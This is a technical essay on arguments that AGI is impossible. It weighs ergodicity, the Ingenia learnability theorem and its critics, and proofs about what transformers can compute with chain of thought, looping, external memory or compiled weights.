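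Landgrebe and Smith distinguish logic systems from complex systems. Explicit equations can capture the behavior of a logic system, such as a pendulum clock, but mathematics can model a complex system only partially and for limited purposes. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They count human beings and their societies as complex systems. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. They argue that if nobody can get an adequate model of the system that produces intelligence, a faster computer won't help.

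Machine learning is supposed to get around this by extracting the model from data. To explain why they think it can't, they use the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once:

$$\frac{X_1+X_2+\dots+X_N}{N}\;\longrightarrow\;E[X]\quad\text{as }N\text{ grows}$$

The left side is the average of a quantity $X$ over the first $N$ steps of a single history, and the right side is its average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a thousand times and a thousand people who each roll it once will both get an average of about 3.5.

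Their example of a non-ergodic process comes from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average growth factor across players and the long-run factor for one player are

$$\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.05\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949$$

The average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round, but almost every player's own wealth shrinks by about 5% a round in the long run, because a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.9. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected average is about $13,150 because a few players win enormous amounts. A player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends with 52 cents, and only about 14% of players finish ahead.

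### From changing data to failed learning

A learning program looks for a function $f$ with a low average error on its $n$ training examples, and its designers use this as an estimate of the error they can expect later:

$$\hat R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\qquad\text{estimates}\qquad R(f)=E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error on one example. The standard guarantees hold only if the examples the program encounters in use come from the same distribution $\mathcal D$ as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the data in use will always include something the training distribution lacks. If so, low training error guarantees nothing about later performance, and they conclude that no sample of human behavior can be adequate.

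The gamble is a poor illustration of this conclusion. Anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out the two multipliers and their odds, and can then correctly predict that most players will lose nearly everything. Wealth isn't ergodic, but the rule that changes it stays the same every round, and a program can learn that rule. Landgrebe and Smith expect this objection and reply that real complex systems don't have such recurrent patterns. Their argument then depends on the absence of patterns, which doesn't follow from non-ergodicity. Human life is full of recurrent patterns, such as grammar, arithmetic and the way dropped cups fall.

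Learning can also succeed without a guarantee. Wei's grid network multiplied numbers far longer than any it had trained on. The standard theory didn't guarantee this, but the network succeeded because the rule it had learned still applied. Wei's transformer, however, failed on longer numbers. Whether a program copes with new data therefore depends on what it has learned, and we can't tell that just from knowing that the data are new.

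Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens that don't occur in their training material. Taken literally, this is false. The leading models in the *Beyond Accuracy* test stayed above 50% accuracy on eight-digit numbers, although there are about 8 quadrillion pairs of such numbers, far more than a training text of trillions of tokens could contain. Landgrebe and Smith may mean new kinds of problems, but then experiments would have to settle whether the prediction is true. They also criticize existing benchmarks, but acknowledge that a bad benchmark doesn't prove that machines lack an ability.

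### Objections from network theory and physics

One objection to any claim that networks can't model intelligence comes from the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and a group led by Kurt Hornik proved in 1989. They showed that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, provided that the layer is large enough. In a later form of the theorem, for any target function $f$, any closed and bounded region $K$ and any permitted error $\varepsilon$, there are weights $A$, $b$ and $C$ such that

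$$\sup_{x\in K}\|f(x)-g(x)\|<\varepsilon,\qquad g(x)=C\,\sigma(Ax+b)$$

The function $\sigma$, which the network applies to each entry, can be any continuous function that isn't a polynomial, such as the rule in a transformer's feed-forward layer that sets negative entries to zero. So if intelligent behavior is a continuous function from inputs to outputs, some network closely approximates it on any bounded range of inputs.

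Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They are right, and the required layer may also be impossibly large. They add that the theorem applies to a bounded region, while new kinds of input keep appearing, and that it assumes a stable function to approximate. This last objection is weaker than it looks. What a person says next depends on everything said so far, but a function can take the whole conversation as its input, as a transformer does, and output probabilities where several replies would be reasonable. The function can't respond to changes in the world that nothing in its input reveals, but people can't respond to such hidden changes either.

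They accept that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". Their argument is therefore about what can be learned, not what can be expressed, although they conclude that AGI is impossible.

A more ambitious objection starts from physics. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything that a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version, now often called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle: a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, because an ordinary one can't simulate quantum systems in his strict sense. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could simulate a brain and do whatever the brain does.

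Landgrebe and Smith give three replies. First, the principle is only a conjecture. Second, even if it is true, a simulation needs the equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. Third, an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible history, so it wouldn't predict what happens in an open environment.

The reply about measurement is the strongest, because engineers can't use a simulation that is possible in principle but that nobody can set up. But it makes the impossibility a limit on what people can find out rather than on what a computer can do. Landgrebe and Smith accept this much, since they are materialists and don't claim that a complex system's behavior would be uncomputable if we knew its equations. Their reply about open environments sets the wrong standard. A living brain also follows a single history and can't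 predict what its environment will do, so a simulation that responded as well as a brain does would be just as intelligent.

### Perfect models and adequate ones

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, gives the fullest criticism of their book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes two meanings of the claim that we cannot model complex systems. It can mean that nobody currently knows a suitable mathematical method, or that no such method could exist. Alan Turing proved an impossibility of the second kind when he showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith also claim the second kind but, Rapaport argues, give evidence only that current methods fall short. Their book cites Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg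 as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, so our failure to imagine new mathematics doesn't show that it is impossible.

Rapaport also asks why an intelligent machine would need such an accurate model. In the book, Landgrebe and Smith say that inexact predictions aren't enough for complex tasks in natural environments, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Human drivers don't have that reliability. Rapaport thinks that a machine only has to get within the range of human ability, and that it can do so with a partial model, since people also use partial models.

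The book answers that even an approximate model of a complex system is bound to fail, because its errors grow exponentially. Such errors do make long-range forecasts difficult, as the weather shows. But an agent that keeps receiving new information can act competently even in a world that it couldn't predict an hour ahead. A driver, for example, watches the road and corrects the steering many times a minute, so small errors don't have time to grow.

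Human beings are the hardest case for the argument. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. A physical system can therefore cope with such surroundings without an accurate mathematical model of them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine couldn't do the same because people would have to model intelligence before they could program it. Yet engineers already train networks whose workings they can't write down. Landgrebe and Smith count such a network as a "huge implicit" model and deny that it could capture a complex system as a whole, but a network may not need to do that to behave competently.

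### A theorem about learning human behavior

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, assume that human thinking is a form of computation and allow that a program for it may run in a reasonable time. But they argue that nobody could find the program in a reasonable time from examples of human behavior.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She has error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that

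$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal D_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

$s$ is a situation described in $n$ bits, $B$ is the set of possible behaviors, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviors that a person might show in $s$. The fraction is the success rate of a random guess, and $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the program has to beat it. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. For example, if one of two possible behaviors is human-like, situations are 100 bits long and the margin is $1/n^2$, the program only has to be right 50.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

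Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows unmanageably as situations get more complex. They start from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of yes-or-no questions with their answers. The task is to tell whether an efficient program of at most a certain size answers every question correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing, given a promise that one of the two is true. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard. An efficient method for it would therefore give an efficient method, possibly one that uses random choices, for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as fitting exams into a timetable. Computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists, but, as Guerzhoy points out, this is unproven.

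Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. We could give it the questions as situations and the answers as behaviors, then test the program it produces on new questions. If any attempt produced a program that did better than guessing, we could conclude that a perfect program exists. If enough attempts all failed, we could conclude that none does. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts the assumption, so no such method can exist.

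Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude from it that AGI is not inevitable, that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, and that the same is true of systems for single human capacities such as language or reasoning.

### The wrong distribution

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that van Rooij and colleagues introduce $\mathcal D$ as the distribution of human behavior, but their proof allows $\mathcal D$ to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof depends on this broader definition because it gives the learning method questions from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have no special connection to people. A method could learn human behavior very well and still fail on those questions. The theorem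 therefore shows that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows how much the gap matters by replacing "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a collection of labeled photographs. The mathematics is the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would even rule out learning to distinguish dark images from bright ones.

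He compares the mistake to one about satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions all hold. The problem is NP-complete in general but easy if every condition involves at most two variables, so one has to examine a particular case to show that it is hard. Human behavior has much structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

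A defender can point out that the theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that these still include many that have nothing to do with people, such as the outputs of a cryptographic function designed to look random. A better defense is that people can carry out algorithms, including ones whose results are very hard to learn, so human behavior itself includes hard cases. But people usually need pen and paper for this, and Guerzhoy notes that learning may become easier if the data include what they wrote down. Bai and colleagues, for example, found that worked solutions let a small transformer learn four-digit multiplication. If the data omit this written work, some cases do become unlearnable, but not in an interesting way, since no amount of intelligence would let a machine predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

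Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that real engineers face a harder task than Dr. Ingenia, because real data are messy, and that the theorem therefore gives a minimum for the difficulty of the real task. This doesn't follow either, because Dr. Ingenia has to cope with every distribution, which makes her task much harder, even though perfect data make it easier in one respect.

Guerzhoy thinks a valid proof that human behavior is unlearnable would have to define human-like behavior mathematically and account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favor some solutions over others. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behavior is learnable. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a bias that suits natural images, and a suitable bias for general intelligence may or may not exist. His criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal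 that had published the theorem. In his later survey of skeptical arguments, he still describes the proof as one about learnable functions in general.

### Imitation, competence and human origins

The theorem requires the program only to do better than random guessing, not to reproduce human behavior exactly. But this standard measures human likeness rather than competence, so a chess program could score badly if it played better moves than any person would consider.

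The low standard also weakens the claim that today's systems fail to meet it. If the behavior is writing the next token of a text, the gpt-oss models choose among 201,088 tokens. Even if a person might plausibly write any of 1,000 of them, a random guess would be human-like only 0.5% of the time. A model that writes fluent English does far better. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly reply that the theorem is about how the required resources grow with complexity, so success at one level of complexity doesn't refute it. But then the theorem also can't show that a system must fail at the level of complexity that people deal with.

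As it stands, the theorem doesn't rule out human learning, because no child has to learn arbitrary patterns. A child learns a language that other people can learn, in a world with stable regularities. A network trained on human text doesn't have to learn arbitrary patterns either, so the theorem doesn't rule out its learning. The proof also doesn't use any property of transformers, so it applies equally to every other learning method.

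Anyone who proved that it is intractable for any physical process to produce human-level intelligence would have to explain how humans came about. Guerzhoy argues that evolution is a physical process that produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, either the usual assumptions about computational difficulty are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. A defender of the theorem can answer that evolution solved a different problem from Dr. Ingenia's because it never had to match a given pattern of behavior, but an engineer who wants general intelligence doesn't have to match human behavior either.

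## What mathematics proves a transformer can and cannot compute

The Ingenia Theorem applies to any learning method, but other theorems are specifically about transformers. They treat the network as a machine with limited resources and establish which problems it could solve with the best possible weights, but not whether training would find those weights.

### Circuits of constant depth

Computer scientists usually compare a transformer with a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates joined by wires that carry zeros and ones. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses a single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth measures how long the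 circuit takes to run, because gates on the same level can work at once, and size measures how much hardware it needs.

Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such a family can solve if the depth is the same for every length, the size grows no faster than a polynomial, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, and gates may have any number of inputs. Even multiplication and division belong to TC⁰. A weaker class, AC⁰, is defined the same way but without majority gates.

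A single pass through a transformer is also a wide but shallow computation. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that one can prove it falls inside TC⁰ by building a small circuit for each part of each layer and joining the circuits. Most parts are easy because they handle only one or two positions at a time. Attention also has to add contributions from all $n$ positions, which takes majority gates to keep the depth constant. Each layer then has constant depth, and so does a stack of 36 layers, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

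The proof assumes that every number in the network has roughly $\log n$ bits, enough to give each position a different number. With a constant number of bits, the network can't spread its attention evenly over a long text, and the limit tightens to AC⁰. A real computer also rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) accounts for this rounding and still proves the AC⁰ limit for numbers with a constant number of bits, which real models use. For precision that grows with $n$, it proves the TC⁰ limit for fixed-point numbers but leaves floating-point numbers as an open problem.

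### Proved limits and conjectured ones

Knowing that a single pass falls inside TC⁰ rules out a particular problem only if that problem lies outside TC⁰, and this is usually unproved. The relevant classes form a chain:

$$\mathsf{AC}^0\subsetneq\mathsf{TC}^0\subseteq\mathsf{NC}^1\subseteq\mathsf{L}\subseteq\mathsf{NL}\subseteq\mathsf{P}$$

NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to $\log n$. L contains the problems a computer can solve with about $\log n$ bits of working memory. NL contains those it could solve with the same memory if it could also make guesses that were always right. P contains those it can solve in polynomial time.

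Only the first inclusion in the chain is known to be strict. For example, no AC⁰ circuits can tell at every length whether a string contains an odd number of ones, so a fixed-depth transformer with constant precision can't either. This limit doesn't depend on any conjecture. But Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. If they were equal, shallow circuits could solve every problem that has an efficient algorithm, and most of the supposed limits on a single pass would disappear. Very few computer scientists expect this, but nobody can rule it out, because the standard methods for proving limits on AC⁰ fail for circuits with majority gates.

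The claims that a single pass can't solve systems of linear equations, and that it can't decide whether a network of one-way streets leads from one place to another, therefore depend on conjectures. So does the best-known example, which is about tracking objects as they move.

### Five cups

Suppose that five cups, labeled A to E, stand in a row and somebody swaps them two at a time. Swapping the cups in the first and second places changes the order from ABCDE to BACDE. Swapping those in the second and third places then gives BCADE, and swapping those in the first and fifth gives ECADB. The task is to give the order after $n$ swaps.

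There is a faster way than following the swaps one by one. Two successive swaps amount to one rearrangement, which we can work out without knowing where any cup is. So we can combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, whereas the depth of a TC⁰ circuit stays fixed.

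Nobody knows how to track five cups through a sequence of swaps in a constant number of rounds. In 1986, David Barrington proved that this kind of tracking is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a method in TC⁰ would make the two classes equal. His version allows any rearrangement at each step, but any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps, so the problem is just as hard when only swaps are allowed. With four cups, however, we can break the problem into a few stages that need only counting, which majority gates can do at constant depth.

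If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most computer scientists believe, then no transformer of fixed depth can solve the five-cup problem in a single pass for every number of swaps. But the problem becomes easy if the transformer writes out the arrangement after each swap. To write the next line, it only has to find the latest arrangement and the next swap, then exchange two letters, and this task doesn't grow with the number of swaps. For a thousand swaps, the transformer writes about 5,000 letters.

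Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on sequences of rearrangements of five objects. Without written working, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five places. With it, even shallow networks did well. Written working also provides more information during training than answers alone, so they tried giving the network the intermediate arrangements as extra training targets, without letting it read them back as input. It still couldn't solve the task well, which suggests that written working helped because the network could use its earlier results.

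### What a chain of thought adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from a given amount of writing. They compared it with a Turing machine, which follows a finite table of rules and reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape. Their main result is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

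CoT(t(n)) contains the problems that some transformer can solve after writing $t(n)$ intermediate tokens, where $n$ is the length of the input. TIME and SPACE contain the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about the given number of steps or cells of tape. A transformer that writes $t$ tokens can do anything that a Turing machine does in $t$ steps, and a Turing machine with about $t$ cells of tape can do anything that the transformer does. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a Turing machine needs at most about $t^2+n^2$ steps to simulate the transformer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

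| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Problems that some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most L, and under slightly different assumptions still only TC⁰ |
| About n | All regular languages, and nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P |

A regular language is a problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. The five-cup problem is an example, because the cups have only 120 possible orders.

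Letting a transformer write a logarithmic number of tokens before it answers adds almost nothing to what it can compute, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which it would help. Li and colleagues explain that there are so few possible chains (only 1,024 for ten binary tokens) that a circuit can examine all of them at once, find the one the transformer would have written and give the same answer. This makes the circuit larger but not much deeper.

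To prove the first half of their result, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine using only its own text as memory. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To determine which symbol the machine will read next, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position on the tape, attends to the most recent step at that position, and copies the symbol written there.

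One difficulty is that attention computes averages rather than sums. If the machine is at position 3, the network gets 3/10 after ten steps and 3/20 after twenty, and these don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalization, a standard operation that, in their simplified form, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and rescales the vector to length one. They combine each average with the reciprocal of the step number:

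$$\phi(x,y)=\mathrm{layernorm}(x,y,-x,-y),\qquad \phi\!\left(\tfrac{3}{10},\tfrac{1}{10}\right)=\phi\!\left(\tfrac{3}{20},\tfrac{1}{20}\right)$$

The two vectors point in the same direction and differ only in length, so rescaling makes them identical and attention can match them. Unlike the usual design, the construction requires attention to select the best matches exactly, prevents any position from attending to itself, and requires a network that can normalize only part of a vector. The upper limits hold with or without these changes.

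Li and colleagues instead treated each token as the output of one gate in a circuit. With $T$ tokens, a transformer can evaluate any circuit of $T$ gates, even with numbers of constant precision. The vector that encodes each position specifies the next gate and its inputs. The designer has therefore already put the algorithm into the network, and may need different weights for each input length.

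The theorems confirm that a single pass has the limit Byrnes described. They also show that a model can overcome this limit by writing, though it may have to write an enormous amount. For an input of $n = 1{,}000$ tokens, $n^2$ is a million and $n^3$ is a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal say that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely to be intractable in practice.

A developer can't always save time by generating many short chains at once and taking a vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) considers a map with two separate regions, where the task is to decide which of two places is connected to the starting point. One chain of polynomial length solves it. But if TC⁰ doesn't contain all of L, a majority vote among polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than chance, because the vote is a shallow computation and still fits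 inside TC⁰ when combined with the short chains.

### More room or more depth

Writing gives a transformer more space for results and more rounds of computation. To isolate the effect of space, theorists add padding, blank tokens that the network can use as workspace during a single pass. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial amount of padding can solve every problem in TC⁰ and no others. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that this result hardly depends on the type of attention or the width of the network, as long as each position has enough memory to store its own number. With constant precision, the class is AC⁰ instead.

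A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly on their own output before it writes anything. With padding and about $(\log n)^d$ loops, it solves exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class solvable by circuits whose depth grows at that rate. *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that padding expands the workspace and looping increases the sequential depth. About $\log n$ loops are enough for the five cups, because TC¹ contains NC¹.

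*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows that the number of loops a computation takes depends on the depth of its circuit, while the length of a chain of thought depends on the circuit's size. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 gates on ten levels. A wide enough looped transformer can evaluate a whole level in each loop, so it needs about ten loops, whereas a chain of thought needs about 1,000 tokens. But each loop recomputes every position, while each additional token takes fairly little computation because of the key-value cache. Sampling tokens randomly also lets a chain of thought approximate the answers to some counting problems that are intractable to solve exactly.

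An ordinary GPT-style transformer can't loop, but its designers can give it more layers. Suppose that one round of combining swaps takes three layers. A 36-layer network could then do 12 rounds in a single pass, enough for 4,096 swaps, and every three layers added would double that number. If the conjecture is true, the network would still fail on long enough sequences, but perhaps only on ones longer than anyone would give it. This doesn't establish whether training would find such a method.

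### Turing completeness

Kolaitis and Sengupta list several proofs that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. People often summarize these results as "transformers are Turing-complete." A class of machines is Turing-complete if, for every function a computer could compute, some machine in the class computes it for inputs of every length.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most of these proofs don't show that a real model is universal, because a real model has a fixed context window and a fixed number of bits for each number. In the proofs, the window usually has to hold the entire input and everything written so far, and the precision often has to increase too, so a longer problem requires a different transformer with more capacity. They consider the results useful for working out what resources a problem requires, but compare these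 transformers to a family of circuits, in which adding a larger circuit for each new input length doesn't make any single circuit universal.

Cui and colleagues make the same criticism of a construction that Qian Li and Yuyi Wang published in 2025. Its precision and the number of bits needed for its weights stay constant, but its context window has to grow with the amount of memory the computation uses, so Cui and colleagues count it as a family of models too.

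For a real model, what happens when the window fills up is crucial. Cui and colleagues analyze a fixed transformer together with the software that decides which tokens it reads next, and find that this software makes a great difference:

- If the software replaces old text with a summary of limited length, the system has a fixed amount of memory. It can recognize only regular languages, so it can't check at every length whether two strings are identical.
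- If the software keeps the tokens in a queue, letting the model read from the front and add to the back, the system is equivalent to a Turing machine whose tape is proportional to the length of the input. A window of two tokens is enough.
- If the model can read and write an external memory, the system can be Turing-complete.

Coding agents such as Codex summarize old text but can also write files and read them later, so the first result doesn't apply to the whole system. However, if the software can run Python, the system is Turing-complete no matter how weak the transformer is.

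### One transformer against an agent

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single fixed transformer with finite precision isn't Turing-complete, even with a chain of thought. For example, the sums 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on all have different answers, and the transformer must get some of them wrong. As the text gets longer, the rounded numbers that encode position begin to repeat and small shares of attention round to zero, so the network eventually can't track how many 1s there are.

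Unlimited precision helps less than one might expect. If we change one token before the last in an input of $n$ tokens, Qiao and colleagues show that the output of a network with $L$ layers changes by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where $C$ depends on the network. Attention scores can't exceed a certain size once the weights are fixed, so no token can keep a large share of attention when enough others compete for it. But changing a single digit can change the answer to a sum. For long enough sums, the network therefore can't maintain any fixed margin between its score for the right token and its score for a wrong one.

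A network that always outputs the highest-scoring token could still be correct if the right token scored only slightly higher than the others. For this case, Qiao and colleagues prove that training has zero probability of producing weights that do all of arithmetic correctly. The proof assumes that the possible results of training are spread continuously over the space of weights and that the network must write out its intermediate steps according to a fixed rule. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing-complete without such conditions. Their network also lacks layer normalization, which Merrill and Sabharwal use to recover quantities that shrink as the sequence gets longer.

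The result changes when transformers with finite precision run in a loop with a memory that can grow without limit. Qiao and colleagues prove that such a system can imitate any Turing machine. One transformer decides what to do next, another carries it out, and simple tools read from and write to the memory. Each turn of the loop imitates one step of the Turing machine. The deciding transformer reads the whole memory at every turn to check whether the imitated machine has halted, but each transformer writes only a short output at a time, and its length doesn't grow with the input. Qiao and colleagues also prove that one transformer can fill both roles.

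The positive and negative theorems are compatible because they allow different things to grow:

| System | What may grow with the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual constructions | Context window and often precision | Can simulate any Turing machine |
| Constant-size construction | Context window, with a different model for each size | Can simulate any Turing machine |
| One fixed transformer with finite precision | Only the length of its text | Fails on some long sums |
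| Agent system with finite-precision transformers | External memory | Can simulate any Turing machine |

Qiao and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. In one, the model answered in a single response, which could include written reasoning. In the other, a loop prompted the model to choose an operation, then to calculate it, and wrote the result back into the expression. At 30 operations, the loop was more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, the loop was sometimes less accurate, because each additional step was another chance to make a mistake.

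This is good evidence that breaking up a calculation makes these models more reliable. But it doesn't test the theorem, because 30 operations fit easily into each model's context window, and some setting of the weights could do all these sums in one response.

### Whether unlimited length matters

A person can't add a million numbers in their head either. Alan Turing based his machine on a human clerk who calculates with pencil and paper, and the endless supply of paper makes the clerk universal. A transformer without external memory is like a clerk without paper. No physical computer is strictly Turing-complete, because its memory is finite. If general intelligence required Turing completeness without external memory, people wouldn't be generally intelligent.

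A finite memory can also be very large. With a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, a 100,000-token window can hold any of about $10^{530{,}000}$ different sequences. A system with that much memory may recognize only regular languages, but this restriction alone hardly limits what it could do in a human lifetime.

The bound on a single token's influence is also very loose for deep networks. For 36 layers, the fraction $(\ln n)^{35}/n$ doesn't fall below 1 until $n$ is about $10^{79}$, close to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The constant $C$ could make the bound tighter or looser. Although the theorem applies to every fixed network of the kind Qiao and colleagues define, it gives little reason to expect a failure at a length people care about.

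A limit at realistic lengths would be much more relevant. A proof that no transformer of feasible size could follow a plan of 1,000 steps, even with written notes, would be strong evidence for the second premise of the argument about missing abilities. None of the theorems here establishes such a limit. They also require a correct answer for every input, which people don't achieve even on short sums.

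### Programs written into weights

Some researchers choose a transformer's weights directly to prove that it can perform a computation. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) traces much of this work to RASP, a programming language from 2021 whose basic operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In 2023, another group produced Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

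For example, a program that copies the letter three places back first subtracts three from the number of each position, which a feed-forward layer can do. It then looks for the earlier position with the resulting number. The compiler turns this comparison into the query and key matrices of an attention head, and the value matrix copies the letter. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the compiler traces how the operations depend on one another, assigns them to layers and stores different variables in perpendicular directions so that they don't interfere. *ALTA* presents a newer language and compiler for finding out whether a transformer fails at a task because of its training or because of a limit of the architecture.

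A transformer can also run programs that it receives as input. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, the input contains both the instructions and the memory. A fixed number of layers carries out one instruction, and a loop runs those layers repeatedly. *Loom* (2026) describes a computer written into transformer weights, about 99.9% of which are zero, with a compiler for part of the C language. The weights do perform the computation, but the transformer offers no computational advantage, since an ordinary interpreter that skips it gave identical results on every program tested.

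These constructions make it hard to argue that transformers cannot express a missing ability. If an ability can be written as a program, a transformer with enough context and tokens can run it. Nobody has a program for forming new concepts in general, so nobody can compile one into a transformer. But proving that no weights could do it, even with a chain of thought, would require showing that no program could, or that every such program needs more time or memory than a transformer can have.

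The amount of computation required is a more serious objection. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) reports that a transformer built at the company Percepta can execute C programs for millions of steps. An ordinary attention head compares each new query with every earlier key, so a million steps would take about 500 billion comparisons. According to daily.dev's *Can LLMs Be Computers*, Percepta gave its heads keys with only two numbers each. The keys are therefore points on a plane, and the best match for any query lies on the outer boundary of the points, where searching among $n$ keys takes only about $\log n$ operations. For a million steps, this is roughly 20 million operations instead of 500 billion. The system produced more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. It is faster partly because it gives up the larger keys of a normal language model.

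The amount of computation also depends on whether the network follows a program instruction by instruction or has the algorithm built into its layers. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) compares the two. An earlier project, QwenPU, put a simulated processor inside the language model Qwen3.5-4B and used it to run a tiny story-writing model with 260,000 weights. The large model had to process about 53,000 tokens for each token of the story. A language model usually does about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If every token went through all four billion weights of the large model, the simulation would take roughly 800 million times as much arithmetic as running the small model directly, compared with Byrnes's guess of a million times for a network that imitates a computer.

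Chawla and Dhiman instead compiled a trained story generator directly into 40 additional layers of a smaller Qwen model. They had to make the arithmetic exact, because the number format that the model uses can't represent every whole number above 256. They therefore designed the generator so that each hidden unit only has to test whether a whole number $z$ reaches a threshold $\theta$:

$$[z\ge\theta]=\max(0,\,z-\theta+1)-\max(0,\,z-\theta)$$

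If the threshold is 10, for example, $z=12$ gives $3-2=1$ and $z=9$ gives $0-0=0$. The large model now needs one token per character of the story, compared with about 25,000 for QwenPU, and writes 85 to 90 characters a second. In the tests, it produced exactly the same characters as the original generator.

This speed requires more storage and makes the predictions worse. The combined model takes up 18.1 gigabytes, or about nine billion numbers at two bytes each, although the generator has only 5.7 million nonzero weights. The generator's loss is 1.145 bits per character, compared with 0.894 for the one QwenPU runs. Qwen3.5 also isn't a pure GPT-style transformer. It combines attention with recurrent layers, and Chawla and Dhiman store part of the generator's memory in the latter.

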